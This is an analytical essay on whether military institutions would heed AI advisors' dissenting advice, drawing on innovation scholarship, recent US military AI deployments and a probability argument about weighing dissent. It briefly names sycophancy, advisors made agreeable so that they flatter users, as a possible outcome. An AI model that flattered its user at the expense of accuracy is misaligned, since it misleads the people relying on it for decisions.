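# Why institutions ignore dissenting advice, and whether AI advisors would be heard

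## Doctrine, dissent and the AI advisors now in military headquarters

Dissenting advice contradicts an organization's official way of doing things, its current plan, or the decision-maker's stated view. Armed forces and governments receive it from junior officers, analysts, scientists and outsiders, and often disregard it, sometimes when it is right. Some may now come from AI advisors, which are AI systems that give assessments, forecasts or options to a person, who then decides. The US armed forces introduced such systems widely in 2026, mostly to save time. It is much less clear what happens when one of them gives advice the institution does not want.

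Police forces, civil services and city governments face a version of the same problem, but armed forces make the best main case because they write down their beliefs about their work and teach them as doctrine.

### What doctrine is for

Doctrine is the body of officially taught principles by which an armed force plans and fights. The Department of the Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) also counts tactics, procedures, terms and symbols as doctrine, and says it is "authoritative but requires judgment in application", so officers may depart from it if they have a reason. Aaron Jackson, who spent almost seven years developing doctrine in Australia, calls it the tangible form of a military's "institutional belief system" in *The Nature of Military Doctrine* (The Strategy Bridge, 2017). A doctrine stands even when a sizeable minority of officers disagree with it, because the institution has endorsed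 it.

Doctrine's oldest use is coordination. The Navy Warfare Development Command's *Doctrine* (2001) reproduces a 1915 passage in which Lieutenant Commander Knox of the US Navy argued that doctrine lets subordinate commanders act quickly and in harmony without referring each decision upward. In an example from the Army's primer, soldiers already know that a change in the main effort also shifts the priorities for fire support and supply, so the commander only has to announce the change. A commander who follows advice that departs from the manual, even when the advice is correct, has to explain what to do, often in a hurry, to people who have practised something else.

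Doctrine is also what armed forces teach. The primer compares it to the medical knowledge a physician must keep current, and calls it the language of the profession. Advice that contradicts doctrine goes to officers who have spent their careers learning to think in its terms.

Doctrine also helps the services argue for money. The US Army looks for solutions to its problems under seven headings: doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, and facilities. It usually starts with doctrine, which is the quickest to change, and a change in doctrine can then justify changes under the other headings, such as a new vehicle or kind of unit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closing the Doctrine Gap*, written in the 1990s, warned that an air force that neglected its doctrine would be at a disadvantage in these arguments, because the Army, Navy and Marine Corps all had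 senior officers linking doctrine to the process that sets equipment requirements. At the time, the heads of the Army and the Air Force openly disagreed over who should control air and missile defenses. Jackson's research on Australia, Canada and New Zealand found that air forces used doctrine largely for professional education, especially to teach the importance of air power and of an independent air force.

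Advice against doctrine may also threaten a service's budget or standing. Scholars of military innovation, who study when armed forces make major changes in how they fight, disagree about how much of the resistance to such advice comes from these interests.

Doctrine does change. The Army tests proposals for how to fight 5 to 15 years from now, discards some and writes others into its manuals. Doctrine can also fail. Jackson's examples are Vietnam, where tactical success accompanied strategic failure, and a 2006 manual that worked in Iraq but failed in Afghanistan. He adds that people tend to blame the manual afterwards, which protects the beliefs behind it from scrutiny.

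### How advice reaches a commander, and where it drops out

No commander can absorb everything that bears on a decision, so armies divide the load among the sections of a staff, as *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains. Each section keeps a running estimate, a regularly updated judgment about its own area, such as intelligence or supply. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* tells staff members to seek out information in their areas, assess how it affects the plans under development, and work it into their recommendations.

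Planning then follows a fixed series of steps. The staff analyzes the mission, and the commander gives guidance. The staff drafts several alternative plans, called courses of action, plays them through in a war game, compares them and presents them to the commander, who chooses one. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists five tests for a course of action. It must be feasible with the available time, space and resources, acceptable (worth its cost), suitable (it accomplishes the task and purpose), distinguishable from the alternatives, and complete.

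Dissenting advice can drop out at four points along this route:

- nobody produces it;
- the staff filters it out;
- the commander hears it and rejects it;
- the commander accepts it, and the organization does not carry it out.

When nobody offers a piece of advice, its absence is hard to notice. In a July 2025 classroom exercise, Army strategists on their basic course worked out US responses to a Chinese cyberattack with help from Donovan, a planning system made by Scale AI. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the students never brought up Taiwan and that nothing in the system's output prompted them to. The human facilitator pointed out the gap at the end. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot, by design, reach considerations that are absent from its inputs and training. One exercise is far too little evidence for that conclusion, and Donovan was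 then running GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. The exercise does illustrate the problem, though, because the software shared the students' blind spot and so did not correct it.

Staff officers can filter out an unusual but sound plan without meaning to suppress it. They can often use arithmetic to check whether a plan is feasible, but they have to judge whether it is suitable and acceptable. By then they have heard the commander's guidance, and they learned their trade from the doctrine that the plan contradicts. They may reject the plan for reasons they all find sensible, in which case the commander never learns that it existed.

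Rejection by the commander is at least visible. It may also be correct, since commanders answer for the result and may know things the staff does not. Rejecting a machine's recommendation is called an override, and researchers look for two bad reasons behind overrides. Algorithm aversion means giving a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, often after seeing the machine err. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice when it fits what one already believes and rejecting it when it does not. The opposite mistake, automation bias, is following a machine's recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong.

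Armed forces have long tried to protect dissent at these middle stages by assigning people to provide it. A red team challenges the assumptions and logic of its own side's plans. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe what they are arguing, and an AI system can also act as one.

Even approval from the top does not guarantee that anything changes. In 1976 General William DePuy, the first head of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, issued a new edition of the Army's manual on operations. Herbert, in *Deciding What Has to Be Done*, credits DePuy with reviving the Army's interest in doctrine but finds that the manual failed to win the Army's confidence, so that the Army had to replace it. Its successor, AirLand Battle, appeared in 1982 and gained wide acceptance. DePuy had rank, a command built for the purpose and an official manual, and still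 could not make the new ideas stick. A commander who adopts an unorthodox plan from an AI advisor has the same problem on a smaller scale. (One can also read the episode as a success for dissent, since the objectors got a doctrine they believed in.)

### What AI advisors do in headquarters in late 2026

The most widely used system is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives US military personnel, defense civilians and contractors access to commercial AI models. The Department of War (as the Trump administration had rebranded the Department of Defense) announced its launch on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as the first model, in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said there were 80,000 AI users in December and 1.5 million people on the platform by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). Fortune (2026) put the figure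 at 1.7 million, in a workforce of 3 million, at the end of August. In late September a senior official repeated that number and estimated that about half a million people used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The same week another official gave a higher count of more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

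These figures count people who opened a tool, and most of what they do with it is ordinary office work, though some is closer to advice. The Department of War says ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that joined the platform in August 2026 together with xAI's Grok, supports "planning, policy, logistics, and administration" on unclassified material. One official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text. The Air Force's Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* says users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". Having several models raises the chance that at least one disagrees with the user, but it also makes it easy to keep asking until one agrees. Harper reports plans to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks as well, which would bring them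 much closer to operational planning.

Agent Network, which the department unveiled on June 25, 2026, works closer to the commander. The commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners, and MeriTalk lists operational planning, predictive targeting and decision-making among its uses. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its software agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". It does not select or strike targets on its own, and commanders keep every decision. That safeguard covers the choice among options but not how the list of options is made. If software does the drafting and screening that staff officers used to do, no human will have looked at the options it leaves out before they are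 dropped.

American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, written by a scholar and Army reserve officer, describes experiments at Marine Corps University in which even basic language models sped up staff estimates and gave planners more options. The same scholar led a team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that compared designs for an AI-assisted staff in three scenarios: a blockade, a missile campaign and an island landing. In the best design, people and AI agents continuously revised the plan together and offered the commander a range of options. The article also warns that users without training tend to rely on the model instead of thinking for themselves.

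Wilcox and Metcalf describe an Army War College war game on July 18, 2025, set in the Pacific, in which a team asked the AI system Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. When the team realized this thirty minutes into play, one member still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. This example of automation bias seems to suggest that officers listen to machines too readily, although these players did not have to give up a doctrine or a plan of their own to accept the advice. Donovan's plan came early and gave them something to build on.

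### The Nellis trial

The most widely quoted figures on AI and military planning come from a US Air Force trial in September 2025. Six industry teams and one from the host, a unit of Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, built tools to generate courses of action, and American, Canadian and British operators used them in a simulated battle. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the AI systems produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People working without the tools took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard.

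Richards and Arrington caution that the tool that scored 97 percent came from a single vendor, which had standardized the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material before the software was applied to the problem. They add that the trial was a two-week sprint, far from regular use in a headquarters. The comparison also sets the best machine against typical human performance. One operator, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from.

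An earlier sprint in the same series, in the summer of 2025, tested matching weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the machines took less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the human teams, with about the same accuracy. The machines were faster than the human teams in both trials, but did better on quality only in the later one.

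The Air Force's scoring criteria matter most for the question of dissenting advice. Viability and tactical validity measure whether a plan could work, given fuel, time, routes and available forces. The courses of action were supposed to follow the commander's intent, so the tools had no occasion to produce advice that the intent was mistaken. If the judges measured validity against accepted tactics, a sound plan that broke with those tactics would have lost points. Nguyen began as a skeptic and came to trust the tools because they saved time and gave the operators a base to build on. Nobody in the trial had to choose between a machine's recommendation and something they had been taught was true.

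### Four views of what happens to unwelcome AI advice

What would happen in that situation is a matter of dispute, and there are four main views:

- Institutions will set the advice aside, as they have often set aside good advice from people, because it threatens established practice and the interests attached to it.
- Institutions should often resist such advice, because doctrine holds tested experience and keeps large forces coordinated, while many proposals to overturn it are wrong.
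- AI advisors will seldom give such advice, because the people who build, buy and use them will make them agreeable, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy.
- Decision makers will listen to an AI advisor where they would ignore a human dissenter, because a machine has no career to advance and no rival service to promote.

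## The view that unwelcome advice is set aside: what scholars of military innovation found

The case that armed forces neutralize advice that contradicts their doctrine rests mainly on the work of political scientists, who since the 1980s have tried to explain why some armed forces changed how they fought in time for the next war and others did not. They disagree about the causes, but most expect a military left to itself to carry on as before. Suzanne Nielsen, an Army officer who reviewed their work in the Strategic Studies Institute's *An Army Transformed* (2010), cites a rule of thumb from the government scholars Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow that the best guide to what an organization will do next is what it is doing now.

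These scholars studied large changes, such as the arrival of the aircraft carrier, and seldom looked at what happened to a single recommendation. A commander can accept one odd plan without the institution changing. Their findings therefore apply better to an AI advisor that keeps giving the same unwelcome warning, such as that a certain kind of unit will not survive the next war, than to one that suggests an unusual route for a convoy.

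### Autonomy and predictability

The field's founding book is Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984). Its argument starts from uncertainty, since armed forces spend years preparing for a war they cannot properly rehearse. In a later essay, which the Niskanen Center summarizes, Posen lists five sources of uncertainty: outside politics, possible intervention by the officials who control the money, the mixed motives of the organization's own members, the lack of realistic practice, and combat itself.

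Officers respond by trying to control what they can. *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, a set of OpenCourseWare notes from MIT, where Posen teaches, describes the consequences. A stable, agreed way of fighting removes one source of confusion, so officers hold on to it. Civilians who might change the plan are another source, so officers defend their independence, and the secrecy they need against the enemy also helps them keep civilians from interfering. An officer, unlike a doctor, has only one possible employer, and so has strong reasons to protect it and to keep disputes private. Loyalty, which holds a unit together under fire, can become conformity. In peacetime, officers also have no battles to show them when they are wrong.

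According to the notes, an army about to go to war may also prefer a poor doctrine that everyone shares to no doctrine, even if someone could prove at the last minute that it was flawed. If so, it could be reasonable to refuse correct advice the week before a campaign, even if the same advice would have been worth taking a year earlier.

In Posen's account, the push for change comes from outside the military, when a worsening balance of power frightens civilian leaders into intervening. They lack military expertise, so they get it from a rival service or from mavericks, officers with unconventional ideas who are willing to work with them. Posen compares Britain, France and Germany between the world wars, and Britain is the clearest case. The Royal Air Force favored bombers, but in the late 1930s ministers insisted on spending more on fighters. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter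 Command, combined the fighters with new radar stations in the air defense that held in 1940. French politicians mostly left doctrine to the army, which kept its slow, centrally controlled "methodical battle" and lost to Germany in six weeks.

AI has plenty of civilian sponsors in Washington. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, issued a strategy in January 2026 that calls for an "AI-first" force. But he is sponsoring the technology, and an AI advisor with an unwelcome message would need a sponsor for that message. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, shows that even a committed sponsor can achieve little without control of the money. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, launched the Replicator program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within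 two years. The money came from the military services' existing budgets. The services insisted on their usual contracts, and a committee drawn from them chose the aircraft. By the deadline in August 2025, the program had delivered only hundreds of systems.

In Posen's account, civilians needed military mavericks because they could not draw up a credible alternative themselves, but a minister with a good AI advisor might be able to do so. Officers who value their independence would then have a new reason to limit the AI's access to data, most of which they hold.

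### Promotion

Stephen Rosen thinks that senior officers, not ministers, bring about major military change. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Rosen defines an innovation as a change in how one of a service's main combat arms fights, or the creation of a new one. Such a change needs a new theory of victory, an account of how the new method would win a war. The process begins when respected officers with conventional careers conclude that the world has changed. They work out the theory, then create a promotion path so that young officers who specialize in the new method can reach high rank. As those officers rise, the service adopts the method. The process is slow, and in Rosen's American cases it ran from 1905 to 1940 for amphibious landings, from 1918 to 1943 for carrier aviation and from 1944 to 1965 for helicopters.

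Carrier aviation illustrates why the promotion path matters. Rear Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain, took charge of the US Navy's new aviation bureau in 1921. He kept aviators inside the Navy's own promotion system, and from 1926 the law reserved command of aircraft carriers for them. A young officer could now learn to fly without giving up hope of commanding a ship.

In *Predicting Military Innovation*, Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999) reached a similar conclusion from very different cases. They studied Israel, North Vietnam and the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay to find signs that US intelligence could use to identify foreign armed forces likely to innovate. Two of the signs they identified were career paths open to reformers and "product champions", senior officers who advocate a new approach. But all three cases were successes, so the study cannot show that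 champions were missing where innovation failed.

Posen and Rosen would give opposite advice to anyone with an unwelcome idea. Posen's account suggests taking it to a minister and finding a maverick to help. Rosen thinks mavericks make poor agents of change, because their reputation keeps them from getting the authority to change anything. He also sees little civilian influence on major innovations. Dowding fits both accounts, because he often quarrelled with the Air Ministry but had also sat on its governing council for years before he took over Fighter Command.

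In a study for the Strategic Studies Institute, Nielsen agrees with Rosen that uniformed officers lead military reform. Civilians made some decisive choices in the US Army's recovery after Vietnam, such as ending conscription, but uniformed leaders designed the reforms. Nielsen also notes that the Army's main task remained high-intensity conventional war throughout. The case is therefore good evidence that generals can improve an army, but weaker evidence that they will accept advice to change its main task.

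On Rosen's account, whether an AI advisor's message is heeded depends on whose career it would advance. Suppose a system keeps reporting that attack helicopters are obsolete. Helicopter pilots are best placed to act on this, but any who did would be arguing against their own chances of a command. Some career paths are tied to new technology. Haelig, in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, notes that the Air Force created two career fields for drone operations and offered incentives to pilots who switched. The Army now has a specialty for AI officers, although Steckler reports that graduates of an existing AI scholar program did worse at promotion than the Army at large. These paths reward people for building or operating the new machines, but not for siding with a machine's recommendation against a superior, and it is hard to see how a service would arrange such a reward.

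Rosen also found, more discouragingly, that peacetime innovation had little connection with better intelligence about likely enemies. Senior officers acted on a broad judgment about how the world was changing, when nobody could know the details. If the same is true today, more accurate analysis, the main thing an AI advisor has to offer, will not make much difference by itself. But it may not be true today, because an admiral in 1925 had very little intelligence to go on, and an AI system with access to satellite images and intercepted messages could offer much more.

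Some of the officers who succeeded hid what they were doing. Pierce distinguishes innovations that improve existing missions from those that disrupt them, and finds that senior leaders often disguised disruptive innovations to help them survive. An AI advisor should not do this, because it would be deceiving the person it advises, so a human ally would have to do the disguising.

### Divided masters

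In *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994), Deborah Avant asks why the British Army adapted to its colonial wars better than the US Army adapted to Vietnam. She assumes that everyone involved wants to keep or increase their political power. Voters choose politicians, who control officers' budgets and careers, and officers learn what is rewarded. In Britain, civilian authority is united in the cabinet, so officers had good reason to respond when the government's goals changed, as they did in the Boer War and in Malaya. In the United States, the president and Congress share control. An army that dislikes what one of them wants can look to the other for support, and over time it develops preferences that neither can easily change.

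The failure of President Kennedy's push for counterinsurgency fits this account. Kennedy made it a personal priority, but the Army made no meaningful move toward it. Andrew Krepinevich's explanation fits equally well. He blames what he calls the "Army Concept", a belief in conventional war and heavy firepower that kept the Army from adopting suitable tactics in Vietnam. One war is not enough evidence to tell whether the Army resisted because it could do so without serious consequences or because it sincerely believed the president was wrong.

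If Avant is right, the same AI advice would have different effects in different countries. If an AI recommended cancelling an aircraft built in forty congressional districts, the service that flies it would have many potential allies in Congress. Under a united government, advice would be more likely to be carried out once the government had accepted it, even if it was bad. But a dissenting advisor has more possible sponsors under a divided government. If a service buries an AI assessment, a congressional committee can still commission another.

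### Options nobody imagines

In the explanations so far, officers know about the alternative and have reasons to resist it. Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) deals with alternatives that officers never seriously consider. Kier studied the British and French armed forces between the world wars and attributed their choices to organizational culture, the shared understanding of what an organization is for and how it should do its work.

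Kier's main case is the French army. In 1928 parliament cut military service to one year for domestic reasons, because the French left feared a long-serving professional army as a threat to the republic. French officers were convinced that one-year conscripts could fight only on the defensive and under close control, so they wrote a doctrine to match. In her view, the one-year term did not make this doctrine unavoidable, and officers with different beliefs about conscripts could have chosen another.

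Posen thinks French doctrine stagnated because civilians left it alone, whereas Kier thinks civilians unintentionally helped cause the trouble through a law that wasn't about doctrine. If Posen is right, more civilian intervention might have helped, but if Kier is right, it could easily have made things worse.

Culture does not always narrow the options. Nielsen cites the historian Williamson Murray, who found that the German army of the same period had a habit of critical examination and enough trust between ranks for officers to admit failures. Isaacson and colleagues left culture out of their framework because they doubted that it could predict much. Their doubt is reasonable, because it is easier to identify the ideas a culture excluded after an army has lost than beforehand.

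In principle, a general-purpose AI model could propose the options that existing doctrine excludes. Its training text includes foreign doctrine, guerrilla handbooks, military history and decades of complaints by retired officers, which gives it a wider range than any staff. An armed force can narrow that range by tuning the model on its own manuals, supplying only its own data, instructing it to follow the commander's intent and grading its plans against accepted tactics. The model may then never produce a plan that departs from doctrine, even if it is able to. Researchers could test this by giving the same problem to a general model and to a version tuned on doctrine, and comparing the courses of action that each leaves out.

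The history of military computing gives some reason to expect narrowing. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper argues that armed forces developed their model of fast, efficient warfare before digital computers existed, and that reliance on computing has arguably only accelerated preferences they already had.

### Change from below

In 2006 Adam Grissom surveyed this literature and sorted it into four schools, which Griffin (2017) restates in *Military Innovation Studies*. The schools explain innovation by relations between civilians and the military, rivalry between services, rivalry between branches within a service, or culture. Grissom objected that in all four, change starts at the top, with generals or ministers deciding and troops receiving the result. Scholars had paid little attention to changes that began in the field.

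One of Grissom's examples is the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun. German troops used it successfully against tanks in the Spanish Civil War, but a German army review of anti-tank weapons in 1937 dismissed it for that purpose. In this case headquarters did set the advice aside, but it did not matter very much, because units used the gun against tanks anyway. It became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War.

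Ukraine's small drones have a similar history. According to a Hoover Institution paper, their use began with individual units and civilian hobbyists who bought, built and modified whatever they could, rather than with a decision by the general staff. Steckler adds that some senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted the small piloted drones, and later the ones guided by fiber-optic cable, because they seemed low-tech, but demand from the front overrode their resistance.

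Change from below often fails to spread through the institution. Griffin describes several studies that followed Grissom's survey. Sergio Catignani, who studied the British Army in Afghanistan, found that good improvisation by units can reduce the pressure on the institution to learn. Nina Kollars studied soldiers who turned cargo trucks into armed escorts, and found that the informal networks behind them solved the immediate problem without necessarily producing lasting change. The US Army tried to build on such ingenuity with Transformation in Contact, a program that let units quickly change how they bought equipment and organized themselves. In May 2025 the Army moved on to a broader Army Transformation Initiative. Small Wars Journal's *The Innovation Imperative* (2025) uses this change to argue that tactical ingenuity is not enough.

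Grissom's objection may be the most encouraging point in this literature for AI advisors. In the four schools' accounts, the advisor addresses a general, but most military users of AI are much more junior. A captain who asks a model for a better way to hide a command post can try the answer without a minister's support or a new promotion path. But captains cannot decide what the army buys, and a unit that quietly works around a bad rule also removes some of the evidence that the rule is bad.

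Other scholars doubt that armed forces are stagnant. Murray and Allan Millett, who edited a set of studies of the interwar years, treat innovation as a natural response to a changing environment. Kimberly Zisk found that Soviet officers paid close attention to new doctrine in the West and adjusted their own. *The Doctrine of Military Change* (O'Brien, 2016) reviews a book by Benjamin Jensen on how the US Army rewrote its doctrine from within, with the help of small groups that developed new ideas and networks that promoted them. These accounts show that armed forces can take in unwelcome ideas, but in each case the ideas had people working for them inside the organization, often for years.

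### Adopting AI and listening to it

Resistance to adopting AI may have little to do with resistance to its advice, though the two are easy to confuse. According to notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the strategist Bernard Brodie thought armed forces would accept improved weapons readily enough but struggle with the implications for doctrine, tactics and organization. The notes suggest that he somewhat underrated resistance to the technology itself.

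Radar is the standard example. Germany had an early technical lead in the 1930s, but its armed forces fitted radar into their existing air defense organization as a replacement for human observers, which saved manpower and changed little else. Britain, though behind in some technical respects, built a new centrally directed air defense network around radar.

The American use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran looks more like the German case. An official of the agency that analyzes satellite imagery told a journalist that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude to the Maven targeting system had raised it to 5,000. Steckler comments that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success or change how the United States fights. Maven helped officers do more of what they already meant to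 do. Whether striking more targets would achieve the war's aims was a separate question, and the answer could have been unwelcome.

Resistance to adoption can also occur without a dispute over advice. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis off Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Testing and training might well have persuaded that captain, but they would do much less to persuade a general who fully understands a recommendation and dislikes it.

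Steckler's longest example, about drones, is the most useful one for understanding dissent because the unwelcome message was about a new program. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired helicopters with drones, which the brigade's commander said raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this by pairing Apache attack helicopters with the aging Shadow drone, but it treated the drone as an accessory for the pilots. Problems appeared quickly, and some units deployed without their Shadows. The Army still continued the program until 2025 and was publishing papers praising it as late as 2024. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, says his squadron won an award as the Army's top aviation battalion partly for its commitment to the pairing. He blames a culture that promotes people who persist and report success, and the lack of any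 channel for junior leaders to raise concerns.

This is one participant's account, but the units' decision to leave the aircraft behind supports it. It also suggests that a dislike of novelty doesn't fully explain how armed forces behave. Steckler finds that they resist new methods but, once committed to one, stick to it just as stubbornly. An AI advisor's recommendation to end a fashionable AI program could therefore meet the same resistance as criticism of a hundred-year-old tradition.

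The most detailed account of an armed force adopting an AI advisor and then ignoring it is fictional. In *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare*, Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023) tell four stories about the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking US officer, on the way to work in 2040. They based the stories on their historical research into how armed forces took up earlier information technologies. In the first, the services experiment with AI but keep their old staffs and ranks. Machines filter information and propose courses of action, but commanders still prefer to settle things with other commanders. This story is modeled on General Gordon Sullivan's attempt to digitize the US Army in the 1990s, which changed the Army more slowly than he had hoped.

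In the second story, from *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II* (2023), bureaucracy is no longer the obstacle. Funding is available, new units form and officers are promoted for leading them, which is much of what Rosen asks for. The old ideas survive anyway. A Marine general wants the best available decision-support software to justify the narrow reading of maneuver warfare he already holds. In another experiment, an AI agent solves tactical problems faster than a veteran sergeant, and the commanding officer reports that it cannot see fighting spirit. That may be true, but it does not address whether the agent's solutions work. The historical model is France between the world wars, where the army never integrated promising work on radar into its ideas about fighting.

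*The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part III* (2023) combines both failures. The chairman has set his digital assistant to talk like a Second World War Marine, and it follows the morning's headlines with remarks he enjoys. Posen's remedy provokes officers to organize online and in Congress against civilian reformers. Cuomo, Jensen and Whyte (2023) describe a success in *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part IV*, so they do not regard failure as certain. Stories cannot show how likely these outcomes are, but they do separate two obstacles that a single reform would not remove: an organization can have the wrong structure for using AI advice, or the right structure and the wrong beliefs.

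### Changes that do not last

Most studies of military innovation stop when a service adopts the change. In *The Innovation Gamble*, a University of Virginia dissertation from June 2026, Justin Magula examines what happens next by comparing eight peacetime innovations, six of them American, one German and one British. Some lasted, but the services rejected others after adopting them at great expense.

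Two capacities separate the successes from the failures. Integrative capacity is how much control an organization has over its way of fighting, its equipment and its structure, which have to change together. Concept validation is rigorous testing before the change reaches the whole force. The presence or absence of these capacities matched the outcome in all eight cases. That fit calls for some caution, because a researcher who knows the outcomes may find more thoroughness in the successes.

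The best comparison is probably between two US Army doctrines from after Vietnam: Active Defense, set out in General DePuy's unsuccessful 1976 manual, and AirLand Battle, which replaced it. The same command produced both within a few years, so many other things were equal. Even AirLand Battle, which lasted, was limited by how far the Army's authority extended. DePuy had left the Air Force out of his plans because reforming one service was difficult enough, according to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The later reformers hoped to do better, but the "air" part of their doctrine was still underdeveloped in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the notes, innovations that involve more than one service are likely to have an especially hard time.

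That is a problem for AI advisors in particular. A system that analyzes a whole campaign has no reason to confine its advice to one service, and some of its best advice may be to move a task or a budget between the army and the air force. No single service can carry that out. AI has more to offer on Magula's second capacity, since models can help run many simulated tests of an idea before anyone buys equipment for it. Skeptics will dispute the assumptions in the simulations, sometimes rightly. Much of the case for resisting advice rests on innovations that an armed force should never have adopted.

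### The effect of a major war

Much of this resistance depends on the absence of a major war. Steckler sorts the barriers to military AI into eight groups, from technical problems to human oversight, and expects them to remain high in peacetime and in limited wars. A total war against an equal opponent such as China would lower most of them, because the threat would produce political will, faster reviews and support at every rank. Some technical and industrial problems would remain, and fitting new systems into a force would still be difficult.

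War should also help an AI advisor by letting it build a track record if it is often right. In peacetime nobody can easily tell a good dissenting assessment from a bad one, because neither is tested. A wartime forecast about where the enemy will attack may prove right or wrong within days.

Rosen's work suggests limits to this. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), an article on whether Rosen was wrong, summarizes his argument that major innovation takes decades of protection and senior support, while the chaos and urgency of war favor smaller adaptations. Rosen also doubts that armies reliably learn from defeat. Defeat shows an army that something is wrong but not what to do instead, and may simply lead to more defeat. An AI advisor could help by proposing an alternative. But to use autonomous drones to full effect, Steckler writes, the United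 States would have to redesign its doctrine, force structure, training and supply, and the next war may not leave enough time for that.

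## The view that institutions are often right to resist

Historians write far more about the good ideas that armed forces ignored than about the bad ideas they ignored. A commander has to deal with both kinds, usually without knowing which is which. If an institution's beliefs are mostly true, much of the advice that contradicts them will be wrong, even when the advisors are competent.

### How much one dissent should count

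Suppose a staff officer thinks a piece of doctrine is 80 percent likely to be right for the situation at hand, but an AI advisor dissents. The advisor answers 75 percent of such questions correctly, whether or not doctrine is right. In 100 situations like this one, doctrine is right in 80, and the advisor wrongly dissents in a quarter of those, or 20. Doctrine is wrong in the other 20, and the advisor correctly dissents in three quarters of those, or 15. So doctrine is right in 20 of the 35 cases where the advisor dissents, or 57 percent. The dissent should make the officer much less sure of doctrine, but doctrine is still more likely to be right.

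Dissent should change an officer's decision only when the advisor's accuracy exceeds the officer's confidence in doctrine. Let *p* be the chance that doctrine is right and *a* the advisor's accuracy. The chance that doctrine is right and the advisor dissents anyway is *p*(1 − *a*), and the chance that doctrine is wrong and the advisor dissents is (1 − *p*)*a*. The second is larger only when *a* is greater than *p*. If doctrine is right 80 percent of the time and the advisor 79 percent, an officer who always overrules the advisor in favor of doctrine will make slightly fewer mistakes than one who always follows the advisor.

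This assumes that both mistakes are equally harmful, which they often aren't. If doctrine is 57 percent likely to be right, the officer should still follow the dissent when wrongly sticking to doctrine would do over a third more harm than wrongly leaving it. If the advisor warns of mines on the usual road and the detour takes an hour, the officer should take the detour, even though the road is probably clear. Even when an institution is right to keep its plan, it can be wrong to ignore the advice, because a fall in confidence from 80 to 57 percent is a good reason to send out a patrol or hold back a reserve.

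The officer also may not know how good the advisor is. Suppose the advisor is equally likely to be 90 percent accurate or to be guessing at random. An accurate advisor would dissent in only 26 of 100 situations, because it mostly agrees with a doctrine that is mostly right, while one that guesses would dissent in 50. A dissent therefore lowers the chance that the advisor is accurate from 50 to 34 percent, and doctrine is still 63 percent likely to be right.

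If the advisor dissents again on an unrelated question, the chance that it is any good falls to 21 percent. If it had agreed with doctrine the first time, the chance would have risen to 60 percent, so anyone who sells such a system has a reason to make it agreeable. Although the officer has reasoned correctly at every step, each dissent makes the next one easier to dismiss, and nobody has yet checked any of the advisor's answers.

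### Changes that armed forces should have resisted

How much to trust doctrine depends partly on how the alternatives have turned out. In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) describes several that turned out badly and uses them to argue that the Pentagon should not yet reorganize its forces around AI. Plummer is a former Army officer who now works for an advocacy group on AI policy.

The clearest case is the Pentomic division of the 1950s. The US Army expected tactical nuclear weapons to decide the next war, so it replaced each division's regiments with five battle groups that could spread out and survive an atomic attack. It changed its command relationships and supply system to match. But the weapons proved politically unusable. The battle groups were too small for prolonged fighting, and their command posts were too fragmented to direct units on the move. The change took nearly a decade,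 and during that time the Army was less ready for the missions it had.

In the early 2000s the Army began to redesign itself again, for Future Combat Systems, a plan for automated and unmanned formations. The technology did not mature, and the Army canceled the program after spending tens of billions of dollars. Plummer also criticizes AirLand Battle, a doctrine most observers count as a success, arguing that its assumptions suited only one theater, but it is hard to think of a reform that would meet that standard.

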